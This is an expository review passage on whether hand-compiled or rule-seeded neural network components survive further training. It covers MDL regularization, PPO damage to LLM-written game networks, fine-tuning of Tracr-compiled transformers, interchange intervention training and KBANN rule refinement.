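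The study compared L1, L2 and no penalty with a *minimum description length* (MDL) objective, which adds the number of bits needed to encode the network to the loss. The MDL code stores each weight as a fraction, so 2/5 takes 13 bits and 1117/50,000 takes 57. L1 and L2 would instead penalize 2/5 more, because it is the larger number.

The main experiments used a genetic search because the MDL term has no usable gradient. The search makes random changes to copies of networks and keeps the copies that score better. In one experiment, it started with one golden network among random ones and could change both the wiring and the weights. In the other, every network started as a copy of the golden one, and the search could change only weights and biases. A golden network disappears from such a search only when a better-scoring network replaces it, so the disappearances described below come from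 the objective rather than from poor search steps.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 11.4 / 0.1 | 13.0 / 0.2 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5 / 1.1 | 10.7 / 1.2 | 15.1 / 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 2.8 | 21.3 / 11.2 | 12.5 / 19.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 5.1 | 7.0 / 21.3 |
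| English fragment | 2.0 / 0.8 | 12.6 / 12.7 | 21.0 / 39.3 | 39.4 / 38.4 |

The table gives the gap on the test strings in percent, first for the search over wiring and weights, then for the search over weights alone. In the runs without a penalty, a cap kept networks below three times the golden network's description length. In all 36 runs without MDL, the final network fitted the training strings better than the true rule did.

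Abudy and colleagues also trained three golden networks by gradient descent. They could not do this for the other three languages, whose golden networks contain steps with no gradient. They trained with Adam for 1,000 epochs, using a step size of 10⁻⁴ and λ = 1 for the penalties. The table below gives the test gap in percent, with the training gap in parentheses.

| Language | Golden start | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
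|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.2 (−0.1) | 0.5 (0.8) | 0.3 (0.0) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.1 (−0.1) | 0.9 (0.5) | 2.1 (0.3) |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8 (0.0) | 1.0 (0.0) | 5.0 (1.1) | 4.4 (1.2) |

Every run moved away from the golden solution and ended with a worse test score. Abudy and colleagues conclude that these solutions are not even local minima of the standard objectives. In the gradient-descent runs without a penalty, the networks fitted the training strings slightly better than before, which is ordinary overfitting. But in five of the six runs with an L1 or L2 penalty, they fitted even the training strings worse than the golden network did, so the penalty itself caused most of the decline in those runs. The penalty was strong (λ = 1), and a weaker one might do less harm.

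These changes look small, and with one run per setting, a shift from 0.1 to 0.2 percent means little by itself. However, the test score detects broken counting poorly because it weights each string by its probability. In aⁿbⁿ, a string with n above 50 has a probability of about one in 55 million, so a network could fail on all such strings and still score almost perfectly. In the genetic search, the L1 network for aⁿbⁿ had a test gap of only 0.2 percent even though it gave some correct symbol a probability of zero. Of the 36 networks found without MDL, 25 made this error, compared with one of the 12 found with it. Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid infinite scores.

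Gradient descent changed the weights' description length much more than the scores. The description length grew 20- to 35-fold because simple fractions turned into long decimals, while the sum of the absolute weights changed by only 1 to 3 percent.

### Why a finite sample favors leaving the exact solution

Abudy and colleagues trained on samples of a few hundred strings, and no such sample matches the true probabilities exactly. In aⁿbⁿ, each string has a 30 percent chance of stopping at n = 1, so we would expect 150 such strings in a sample of 500, but 160 would not be unusual. With 160, a network that raises its probability of a b after the first a from 0.30 to 0.32 lowers its total loss on the training set by about 0.7 bits. The same change raises its expected loss on new strings by 0.001 bits per string. The exact solution therefore has a slightly higher training loss than this nearby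 network, and gradient descent moves the weights away from the exact solution.

A network can save more bits on the longest training string. If that string has n = 20, a network that always predicts b after the twentieth a saves 1.7 bits each time the string occurs, but it also gives every longer string a probability of zero.

More data reduces the first effect. With 50,000 strings, the typical error in the observed frequency falls from about 2 percentage points to 0.2, but it doesn't reach zero. Any finite sample also has a longest string.

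The MDL objective penalizes such adjustments by counting the bits needed to describe the network as well as the data. The golden network, the exact solution for aⁿbⁿ, takes 139 bits to describe, and the training strings take another 1,532, for a total of 1,671. The network found without a penalty reduced the strings to 1,488 bits but took 430 bits itself, for a total of 1,918, which is 247 more than the golden network's. Encoding a special case would lower the total only if the case appeared often enough in the data to save more bits than it added.

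This comparison favors MDL somewhat, because the golden networks for several of the languages came from earlier searches that already minimized description length. As expected, MDL left the networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1 at 139, 241 and 113 bits. The networks that Abudy and colleagues built by hand are a harder test. The search over wiring and weights shrank the one for nested sums from 967 bits to 431 without a loss of accuracy. It also shrank the one for the English fragment from 870 bits to 414 and the one for Dyck-2 from 579 to 327, each with a test gap of 2 percent.

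So MDL is more likely to preserve the rule than the implant. If a shorter network does the same job, the search will replace the designer's wiring, and whoever checked the original would have to check the new network too. MDL also takes much more computation. Each genetic search ran on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while the gradient-descent runs finished on a personal computer in under an hour.

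### Game players written by language models

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) found much faster damage in larger networks. Language models read the source code of unpublished puzzle games and set all 57,289 weights of a recurrent network that takes the screen as input and chooses actions. The language models could test their networks on some levels and revise the weights, but they weren't allowed to train the networks. About 97 percent of the weights they wrote were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. These weren't golden networks in the strict sense, since even the best language model's networks succeeded in only 56 percent of attempts on levels that model hadn't seen.

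Lehmann then trained 18 of the players, which three language models had written for six families of games. The training used *PPO* (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method in which the network plays the game and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward than expected. Average success on held-out levels fell from 0.50 to 0.01. It had already collapsed by the first checkpoint, after about 16,000 of 300,000 game steps.

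Gentler training did less damage. A "structure-preserving" version of PPO kept all zero weights at zero, penalized changes in behavior, and spent the first 50,000 steps training only a separate network that estimates future reward. It ended at 0.08 to 0.10, while plain gradient descent with a very small step size (10⁻⁵) ended at 0.22 to 0.25. Lehmann tested 132 combinations of game family, writer, training method and reward. In none of them did the trained network beat both the original written network and a network trained the same way from random weights.

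Lehmann added random noise to the same 18 players to test whether PPO was learning something harmful or only disturbing the weights. The noise is scaled to the typical size of the weights in each array. The starting value differs slightly because the scores come from fewer episodes.

| Change to the written weights | Held-out success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Noise of 10⁻⁷ on all weights | 0.31 |
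| Noise of 10⁻⁷ on nonzero weights only | 0.45 |
| Noise of 10⁻⁴ on all weights | 0.05 |
| PPO, first checkpoint | 0.04 |
| Random update of the same size as PPO's | 0.06 |

A relative change of 10⁻⁷ is close to the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that store the weights. By the first checkpoint, PPO had changed the weights by about 10⁻⁴ overall, a thousand times as much. A random update of that size did about as much harm as PPO's, so the direction of the update hardly mattered. Small-step gradient descent gave a similar result, with 0.29 for the trained weights and 0.27 for random changes of equal size.

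Much of the harm from the smallest noise came from the weights that should have been exactly zero. Lehmann notes that written networks often rely on large multiplications and exact cancellations. One part of this network applies the same weights 128 times in a row at each game step. An error that grew by 20 percent with each pass would end up more than ten billion times as large. This may be how a tiny amount of noise in a zero weight can change the chosen action.

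Lehmann also asked language models for weights that would survive noise of 10⁻³. Two of the three models produced them, with success only 3 and 8 percentage points below that of their standard networks. These robust networks kept most of their success under noise up to 10⁻³, about 10,000 times the amount that halves the success of standard weights. PPO still destroyed their performance, and the success of GPT-6 Astra's robust players fell from 0.62 to 0.07 after the first update and to zero by the end.

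The reason is that PPO's first update was also 10 to 100 times larger on the robust weights. It typically changed them by 10⁻³ overall and by about 10⁻² in the most affected array. Random noise of 10⁻² breaks the robust players too. Robust weights probably avoid very large values, so a step of the same absolute size would change them by a larger fraction.

Lehmann's result covers a narrow range of training. A level counts only as solved or unsolved, which gives reinforcement learning little to learn from, although a second reward that measured progress toward the goal didn't rescue the players. Some of the written players hardly worked before training, so the result rests mainly on three or four game families, three of which Lehmann had already used in a preliminary study. The PPO settings were chosen for training from scratch, and 29 of the 108 standard runs broke down numerically and counted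 as zero. Lehmann didn't test supervised fine-tuning, where each example carries a correct answer and the gradients are usually less noisy.

### Two causes that need different remedies

Abudy and colleagues' golden networks lost accuracy because the objective gave another solution a better score. Lehmann's players failed because the steps were too large for brittle weights. The training score can distinguish these causes. In the genetic searches without MDL, the fit to the training strings improved while the test score got worse. In Lehmann's experiment, success also fell on the levels used for training, from 0.70 to 0.08 by the first checkpoint, so PPO had made the players worse at what it was training them to do. It is also useful to compare the real update with a random one of the same size, since an objective that favors a particular solution should produce a different result from noise.

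If the objective causes the drift, smaller training steps only delay it, so the objective has to change. More and longer training strings bring the optimum closer to the exact solution, and a description-length term can make the exact solution the optimum. Removing L1 or L2 regularization stops the pull toward small weights but doesn't prevent overfitting. Penalizing distance from the hand-built weights instead of from zero would keep the network near its starting point, but an exact counter can fail even when its weights are only slightly off.

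If the steps are the problem, a better objective won't help, because the first update can destroy the component before training starts to favor the right solution. Smaller steps help, but in Lehmann's experiment the players kept only about half of their original success and learned nothing useful. Weights that tolerate noise help only if the steps stay within that tolerance. A developer could measure how much noise each array of weights survives and cap that array's total change below that level. Lehmann trained the robust weights only with standard PPO, so it is still unknown whether combining them with such a cap would work.

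Freezing the component protects its own weights from both causes, but also prevents training from improving them. Another option is to write the component again after training. Lehmann gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol some players that reinforcement learning had left with almost no success. The models brought them back to about the level of their freshly written networks, but mostly by replacing the weights. They changed more than 99.9 percent of the weights in 21 of 23 cases, so almost nothing from the training was left.

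## Compiled transformers that are then fine-tuned

Golden networks keep training on a task they already solve. In practice, people more often take a network with a component built for one task and fine-tune it for another. Jain and colleagues did this with compiled transformers, whose original mechanism they knew exactly. Later studies of fine-tuning often refer to their results.

### From counting one letter to counting another

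Jain and colleagues used Tracr to compile a transformer that counts the letter "a" in a string. It has three blocks, each with one attention head and a two-layer MLP. The program marks every "a", selects the marked positions and returns how many it selected. They then fine-tuned the network to count "b".

Some training strings offered a shortcut. In these *linked* strings, the numbers of a's and b's always differed by the same amount, so a network could count the a's and add that amount. The share of linked strings ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and the step size from 0.0001 to 0.1. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, with 96 strings per step.

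Compiled weights are awkward to train because most of them are exactly zero, which tends to cause sudden jumps in the gradient, especially with optimizers such as Adam. Jain and colleagues therefore used gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and added a little random noise to the weights before training. The noise didn't hurt the counter, although tiny amounts of noise had badly damaged Lehmann's game players. It also gave nonzero starting values to weights that had been zero, which a competing path needs before it can grow.

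The table gives the accuracy at counting b's, in percent, on strings without the link.

| Step size | 0% linked in training | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 98.8 | 95.9 | 97.0 | 39.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 27.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.0001 | 28.7 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The networks trained only on linked strings scored 94 to 100 percent on new linked strings at every step size. They fitted their training data without learning to count b's.

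Jain and colleagues write that the circuit changed only with a larger step size and no link, but their results support a weaker condition, under which some training strings can be linked. At a step size of 0.01, the network learned to count b's even when 80 percent of the training strings were linked, and at 0.1 even when 90 percent were. The shortcut fails on the unlinked strings, and the resulting error can train the network to count properly.

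The results at small step sizes call for more caution. With a step size of 0.001 and half the strings linked, the network scored 90.9 percent on linked strings and 2.3 percent on the others, or about 47 percent on a mix like its training data. With no linked strings, it reached only 27 percent. Fine-tuning hadn't succeeded in these runs, so they don't show that a network can learn a new task and leave the old circuit alone. The runs with only linked strings are better evidence because the network learned what its training data required.

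### The wrapper inside the compiled network

An *attention map* shows how strongly each position in a string reads from every other position. In the compiled network's map, the counting head reads only from a's. After fine-tuning on unlinked strings with a step size of 0.001, the head still read only from a's. At 0.01 it also read from b's, and at 0.1 the compiled pattern had broken down. When every training string was linked, the head read almost nothing from b's at 0.01 and kept reading from a's even at the largest step size.

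To find the part that fine-tuning had added, Jain and colleagues measured the loss on the original task of counting a's. They multiplied each weight by its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would fall if that weight were zero, and deleted the weight with the largest product. In networks fine-tuned on linked strings at step sizes of 0.001 or 0.01, deleting this weight raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 points. The networks still gave a range of answers afterwards, so the gain didn't come from repeating one common number. Deleting a weight can't add a counting circuit, so the original one must have survived fine-tuning.

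The wrapper was probably more complicated than "count the a's and add a constant". A network that did exactly this would never return the number of a's itself, but the network trained on linked strings at a step size of 0.1 returned that number on 36 percent of unlinked strings.

A second test, *reverse fine-tuning*, trained the network on its original task again with a smaller step size. A network that had learned to count b's at a step size of 0.01 recovered its count of a's with steps of 0.0001, but one fine-tuned at 0.1 did not recover with steps of 0.001. Fine-tuning therefore wrapped the compiled counter when all the strings were linked, and overwrote it at the largest step size when enough strings were unlinked. The case in between, with a step size of 0.01 and no links, is harder to classify because the head now also read from b's, but enough of the old circuit remained for very small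 updates to restore it.

### A second compiled program

Jain and colleagues also compiled a network that finds the fifth-largest letter in a string, and fine-tuned it to return the letter at a different rank. The first block sorts the letters by comparing each with all the others, and the third block reads the letter at the required rank. In linked strings here, the old and new answers were a fixed distance apart in the alphabet. The table again shows percent accuracy on unlinked strings.

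| Step size | 0% linked in training | 100% linked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.1 | 88.6 |
| 0.001 | 28.5 | 14.0 |
| 0.01 | 52.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.1 | 99.3 | 37.8 |

With the smallest step sizes, the attention maps showed that the network reused the compiled sorting intact for the new task and changed only how it read the result. Step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01 distorted the sorting without replacing it with anything as good. At 0.1, accuracy was high again, but the network no longer used the compiled sorting. A moderate step size may therefore be worse than a very small or a large one.

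The link hardly mattered at the smallest step size. For the counter, the shortcut required a much smaller change than the correct solution, which needed a new attention pattern. For the sorting network, the correct solution was a small change, because the program only has to look for a different rank. Fine-tuning seems to favor whichever useful change is close to the existing weights, which for the sorting network was the correct solution.

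### Networks that had learned to count

The same study includes small transformers, with about 3 million weights, that learned to count from data instead of from a compiler. They read strings generated by an artificial grammar, with a prompt that names the letter to count. In one group, only 0.1 percent of the counting examples before fine-tuning asked for b's. In another, 30 percent did. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned both groups to count only b's. These are the results on unlinked strings after 10,000 steps at a step size of 0.00001, a hundredth of the one used in the original training:

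| Earlier practice with "b" | Fine-tuning strings | Counts "a" correctly | Counts "b" correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None linked | 10.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | All linked | 17.5% | 0% |
| 30% | None linked | 97.5% | 100% |
| 30% | All linked | 41.2% | 19.6% |

The network with more practice could learn from unlinked strings and keep both counts, although the fine-tuning data never required it to count a's. The last row is more worrying because a shortcut replaced a correct ability that fitted the same data. This network could already count b's with 99.9 percent accuracy, but its score fell to 90.1 percent after 1,000 steps on linked strings and 19.6 percent after 10,000. A network could likewise stop using an implant if a simpler rule gives the same answers on all the training data.

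The evidence for wrapping in these learned networks comes from deleting 5 to 15 neurons, whereas in the compiled counter it came from deleting a single weight. Linear probes could usually still read the number of a's from the middle layers. Reverse fine-tuning restored the count of a's within 100 to 1,000 steps in networks with more practice at counting b's, but took about 3,000 steps in networks with little practice. A control that had never counted a's needed 4,500 steps and a larger step size, so the networks with little practice had a moderate advantage over it.

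A wrapper can also depend on the prompt. Jain and colleagues trained networks to count letters using three different instruction tokens. The first token appeared with all the letters, and the other two only with a's. They then fine-tuned the networks to count b's under the first token. The networks could no longer count a's under that token, but they still counted a's perfectly under the other two if their earlier training had included enough counting of b's. Someone who tested only the first token would have concluded that the ability was gone.

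They even trained networks to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. The original count of a's returned about as quickly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

### How long a wrapped circuit lasts

These experiments stopped after 10,000 fine-tuning steps. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained for much longer and found that what lies under the wrapper eventually erodes.

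Transformers were first trained on an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in six ways. They were then fine-tuned on strings that used only three of the six, with no penalty for using the other three. At first, about half of the expansions in the networks' own output were ones left out of the fine-tuning strings, but this share soon fell almost to zero.

To test whether the networks could still interpret the deleted rules, Luo and colleagues used those rules in the earlier part of a string and had the networks continue it using only kept rules. The networks did this nearly as well as possible long after they had stopped producing the deleted rules. Their internal representations also encoded deleted and kept versions of the same symbol as equivalent. Both signs of this ability began to fade together, but only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

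The time until the behavior disappeared was inversely proportional to the step size η, and the time until the representations faded was inversely proportional to η². A simple calculation explains this. After t steps, updates that all push in one direction move a weight by about ηt, while random updates partly cancel and move it by only about η√t. The time needed to move a fixed distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for directed updates, as with the behavior, and to 1/η² for random ones, as with the representations.

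So a consistent gradient changes the behavior, and accumulated noise causes the later damage. Weight decay made the damage happen sooner, while a pull toward the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it. Luo and colleagues saw the same two stages in a transformer trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one. Wrapping may therefore be a stage before a component is overwritten. This would also fit the compiled counter, which survived 10,000 steps at 0.01 but not at 0.1, although the two studies used different optimizers.

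In other small-model studies from 2026, a suppressed ability also often survived, but the way to recover it varied. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes networks that recovered an erased logical clause after fine-tuning on unrelated clauses. Their weights moved in almost exactly the opposite direction to the original erasure. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), restoring a single bias, the constant added to a neuron's input, partly exposed a suppressed feature when the representation beneath it was held fixed during training. If the representation could also change, restoring the bias could have no effect. A test that removes one weight may therefore miss a surviving circuit whose inputs have moved.

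### From toy networks to pretrained models

Compiled networks are useful for finding out what can happen to an implant, because the experimenter knows the correct attention pattern before training begins, but they provide little evidence of how often it will happen. The counter has three attention heads and one program, so fine-tuning has only one existing skill to build on. A language model has many partly relevant circuits, any of which could help it bypass an implant. Its features also share directions in the residual stream, so training on one skill can disturb another. A one-program Tracr network can't reproduce this interference, because it has only one skill and Tracr gives each variable its own direction. Lindner and colleagues advise treating experiments on compiled networks as a minimum bar.

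Studies of pretrained models differ on how much fine-tuning changes existing circuits. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) examined GPT-2 small on a task where it has to choose a number greater than an earlier one. After three epochs of fine-tuning, the circuit closely resembled the original, an attention head examined in detail worked as before, and the model had amplified its existing mechanism. But *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) chose tasks on which fine-tuning improved performance, and found new circuits in which the connections between components had changed more than the components themselves.

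These findings are compatible if the outcome depends on what the model could already do. Earlier practice also made a large difference in the grammar networks. The training method may matter as well. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) surveys earlier work, including cases where fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit or added a wrapper around it. In another case, direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, led a model to bypass an ability without removing it.

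*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes from several of these studies that current fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits, which would also make safety training easy to undo. This conclusion is fair for short fine-tuning on tasks close to what a model already knows, but it fits less well with long training, large steps or a task that needs a new mechanism.

### Training a network to contain a given circuit

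In all these experiments, the loss rewarded only correct answers and, in some cases, small weights. An experimenter can also add a term that rewards the intended mechanism. *Interchange intervention training*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, does this by using the value-swapping test as a training objective.

The experimenter starts with a program and assigns each of its variables V to a part of the network, Π(V). For two inputs b and s, the program runs on b, but with V set to the value it would have on s. The network also runs on b, with the activity in Π(V) replaced by its activity on s. The loss penalizes any difference between the two outputs:

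L = Σ Loss(program on b with V from s, network on b with Π(V) from s),

summed over pairs of inputs.

This objective never intervenes on the parts of the network that have no assigned variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of three nodes. The assigned node does this, but the other two add x and −x to the output. On x = 1 the network correctly returns 5. If the assigned node receives its value from x = 4, the output is 14, which matches the program, so the network passes every test in the objective. But if only the second node receives its value from x = 4, the output changes to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, even though that node should have no effect.

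*Strict* interchange intervention training penalizes this. It swaps values in the unassigned parts too, and requires the network to keep giving the correct answer for b. Gupta and colleagues compared both methods on 16 programs compiled with Tracr. For each program, they trained a new transformer with up to four attention heads per layer, more than the program needed, and assigned the program's heads to randomly chosen ones. Without the extra penalty, all the networks passed the swap tests on the assigned parts, but many parts outside the circuit still affected the output. With the penalty, those parts had little effect. A network can therefore pass an ordinary swap test perfectly and still have an active side channel.

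The strict networks also have limits. Each runs only one small program. The penalty applies only to inputs like those in training, and it allows an unassigned part to make a constant contribution. When Gupta and colleagues replaced each part's output with its average, only the intended circuit mattered, but other parts also mattered when they used zero instead. They note that this could mean the circuits aren't entirely faithful, but zero is also an unreliable replacement.

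Sun and Toneva used this technique to generate their 600 permutation checkers. Gupta and colleagues built their networks to test interpretability tools. The networks' weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than compiled weights do, so they would also make good starting points for a fine-tuning experiment like that of Jain and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues' results show that training can keep a circuit in place while the loss requires it, but not what happens when later training drops that requirement.

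Training can also make an existing circuit in a pretrained model easier to isolate. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) further trained GPT-2 to concentrate a behavior in fewer connections, using the name-completion circuit as a test. Some heads in this circuit copy a name into the answer, and others keep them from copying the wrong name. Swapping the values of the second group produced the predicted answer in 64.5 percent of cases in the original model and 93 percent after the extra training. Swaps at the copying heads succeeded 99.5 percent of the time in both models, so testing only the circuit's final step would not have revealed the difference.

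### Compressing a compiled network

When Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled networks, they tried to preserve the original mechanism by penalizing changes in each layer's output. Their sorting network still switched to a different encoding.

The program that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens fared better. Its residual stream shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. In a version with 8 dimensions, the mark for "x" and the running fraction mostly kept their own dimensions, while the position codes shared dimensions. The dimensions for the letters "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, because the program's output depends only on whether each letter is "x".

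That is harmless for this program, but it could disable an implant that serves another purpose. Suppose a second component were meant to raise an alarm at the letter "c", but the training data never required it. Compression would remove the component's input, even if all its own weights were frozen. The penalty on layer outputs protects information only if it is strong enough to outweigh the benefit of discarding that information.

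### Copying a program's values into GPT-2

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) applied the idea of matching internal values in a pretrained language model, GPT-2-large. They used Tracr to compile one program that adds two whole numbers, one that counts x's and one that checks whether several kinds of brackets balance. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 so that a linear map could read the compiled network's residual stream from GPT-2's, rather than inserting the compiled weights directly.

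The loss has three parts of equal weight. One rewards correct answers on the task, and another keeps GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text close to the original. The third aligns the two residual streams:

L_ALG = average over layers of 1 − cos(mapped GPT-2 values, compiled values),

where the cosine is 1 if both lists of numbers point in the same direction.

With alignment alone, GPT-2 could encode the program's values without using them, so Vergara-Browne and Soto added a bottleneck during training. After the last aligned layer, they kept the part of the residual stream that the linear map reads and replaced the rest with the corresponding values from another example. Later layers could then get information about the current example only through the program's variables.

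The fine-tuned models scored 99.9 percent on brackets, 99.2 percent on counting and 95.0 percent on addition. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning and the same protection for web text scored slightly higher on all three. Performance on unrelated text barely changed with either method. To test whether the model used the copied variables, Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to the directions that hold them, which hurt performance much more than adding noise to random directions.

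The noise test shows that the answers depend on those directions, but it can't show that the model runs the program. Inputs unlike the training data are more informative:

| Task | Change in the test data | With the program's values | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Almost balanced strings | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets | Three times the length | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets | An additional kind of bracket | 99.1% | 84.3% |
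| Addition | Many carried digits | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting | Only x's | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting | Three times the length | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Counting | Other letter is z instead of y | 4.6% | 3.0% |

The bracket program gave GPT-2 a clear advantage on all three tests, but the counting and addition programs gave it almost none. Some of the tests lie outside what the compiled programs can handle, so not every failure counts against the method. But accuracy fell from 99.2 to 4.6 percent when the other letter was changed, even though the number of x's doesn't depend on whether that letter is a y or a z. On this task, GPT-2 had learned to reproduce the program's intermediate values for familiar strings, and Vergara-Browne and Soto accept that it probably stops representing them on very different inputs.

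Each experiment used a single random seed, so smaller differences in the table may be chance. Still, the method passed its own test of use on the training distribution but failed to carry over two of the three programs. Matching a component's values teaches a network what the component returns on the examples it sees, but the network still has to learn a way to compute those values that works on other inputs.

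## Networks given rules or fixed parts at the start of training

Hand-written rules can be useful even if they are inexact. In the early 1990s, several researchers gave neural networks rules they knew were incomplete or partly wrong, and relied on training to improve them. They wanted the network to keep the correct parts of a rule and change the rest, so they didn't count a changed rule as a failure.

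### Rules as a first draft

The best-known method is KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik (1994) describe in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. It starts with rules such as "A is true if B, C and D are true and E is false". Each conclusion becomes a unit in the network, and each condition becomes a link into that unit. The unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold θ and converts the result into an activation between 0 and 1:

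activation = 1 / (1 + exp(−(weighted sum − θ))).

A condition that must be true gets the weight ω, and a condition that must be false gets −ω. With P positive conditions, the threshold is θ = (P − ½)ω. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, so the threshold in this example, which has three positive conditions, is 10. If the rule applies, the weighted sum is 12 and the activation is 0.88. If C is false, the sum is 8 and the activation is 0.12. When several rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own unit, and another unit with a threshold of ω/2 becomes active if any of those units is active.

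To let the network learn more than the rules, KBANN then adds inputs that the rules don't use, extra hidden units if the user asks for them, and links of weight zero between neighboring layers. Finally, it adds a small random number to every weight and trains the whole network by gradient descent. Users can freeze a rule by declaring it "definitional".

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on recognizing promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. They used 53 promoters, 53 other sequences, and rules from the biological literature. The rules required matches at two binding sites and a pattern related to the DNA's conformation, or twist. These rules were so strict that none of the promoters satisfied them.

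After training on 80 examples, KBANN had an error rate of 7.5 percent on new sequences. An ordinary network that started with random weights was about 4 percentage points worse with the largest training set and about 20 points worse with small ones. KBANN needed only about 15 examples to get within 5 points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. The second task was to find the boundaries of the DNA segments that cells cut out when they make proteins. KBANN was again much better with few examples, but it was 2 points worse with the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept KBANN from finding a very different solution.

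They also tested which part of the implant helped. A network with KBANN's wiring but random weights did no better than an ordinary one. Connecting an ordinary network mainly to the inputs that the rules mention helped somewhat, but the best such network was still significantly worse than KBANN. The rule weights therefore mattered, in combination with the wiring. These tests show that the rules were a good starting point, but not whether they survived training.

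### What training did to the rules

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, translated trained networks back into rules to find out what was left of the inserted ones. Their method groups similar weights, averages each group, deletes groups that make no difference and retrains the thresholds. It then expresses each unit as a rule, often of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true".

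The promoter network lost its conformation rules during training and then required only the two binding sites. Another learning program, which edits rules directly, also dropped the conformation rules, so they were probably of little use for this task.

The binding-site rules had become less strict. The original rules required exact matches, but real promoters often don't match exactly. At one site, three important letters each occur with a probability of about 0.85, so if they were independent, all three would occur in only 61 percent of promoters. Most of the extracted rules allow partial matches, and some count certain letters as evidence against a promoter. One of the four original rules for the other site was unchanged.

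By the definitions used here, training either bypassed or overwrote the conformation rules. The extracted rules don't show which, because their units may still recognize the same patterns without affecting the answer. Training overwrote most of the binding-site rules, but the network still uses their units to detect the same sites, as KBANN's designers intended.

The extracted rules are also an imperfect record of the network. They gave the same answer as the promoter network on 99 percent of the training examples, but agreed with it on only 10 percent of the examples it got wrong. The method also assumes that each unit still represents what it did before training, and gives the new rule the old name, which would be misleading if training had repurposed the unit. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable, but cite earlier work that questions whether this is true in general.

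Later authors were less confident that KBANN preserves rules. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) reports that learning new rules often corrupts the initial ones. *Connectionist Theory Refinement* points to a likely reason. KBANN adds no hidden units during training, so it can only modify the rules it already has. If a rule is missing, the network may have to change a correct rule to compensate. But *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories* argues that many small changes are unlikely to reorganize the rules fundamentally. Both claims can be true if individual rules change but their overall organization survives.

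Training doesn't always repair wrong rules. KBANN still did better than an ordinary network even when Towell and Shavlik added one irrelevant condition to the promoter rules for every two original ones, but it did worse than an ordinary network when they reversed 30 percent of the conditions. A reversed condition is probably harder to repair because training has to change the sign of its weight, whereas the weight of an irrelevant condition only has to shrink.

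They found a clearer failure on an artificial task with 432 possible examples, where the correct rule was that exactly two of six conditions hold. They damaged this rule in 15 different ways before inserting it. With seven of these versions, the network couldn't even learn its training examples. These seven were worse than no rules, since an ordinary network reliably learned the whole task from 47 percent of the examples.

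### Revising rules in recurrent networks

Experiments with recurrent networks had more encouraging results. The rules in these experiments describe a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. An automaton that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s, for example, has two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them whenever it reads a 1.

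In *Inserting rules into recurrent neural networks*, Giles and Omlin used networks with *second-order* connections, in which each weight multiplies the product of a state unit and an input unit. A single large weight can then encode a rule such as "if the state is even and the input is 1, go to state odd". In *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints* (Omlin and Giles, 1992), even weak hints of this kind made training about ten times faster.

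Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks*, tested how training affects correct and incorrect rules. They inserted rules into a network, trained it on strings from a randomly generated grammar, extracted an automaton from the network and compared it with the original rules. The network had kept the correct rules and corrected the wrong ones. *Extraction, Insertion and Refinement of Symbolic Rules* (1993) reports the same result for networks that started with only some of the rules.

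These results show that the rules survived in the network's behavior, but not necessarily in the weights that originally encoded them. An extracted automaton shows which transitions a network makes, but not whether training moved them to other units. The training strings also provided evidence for or against the rules, so training could correct them, but it would not correct a transition that never occurs in those strings.

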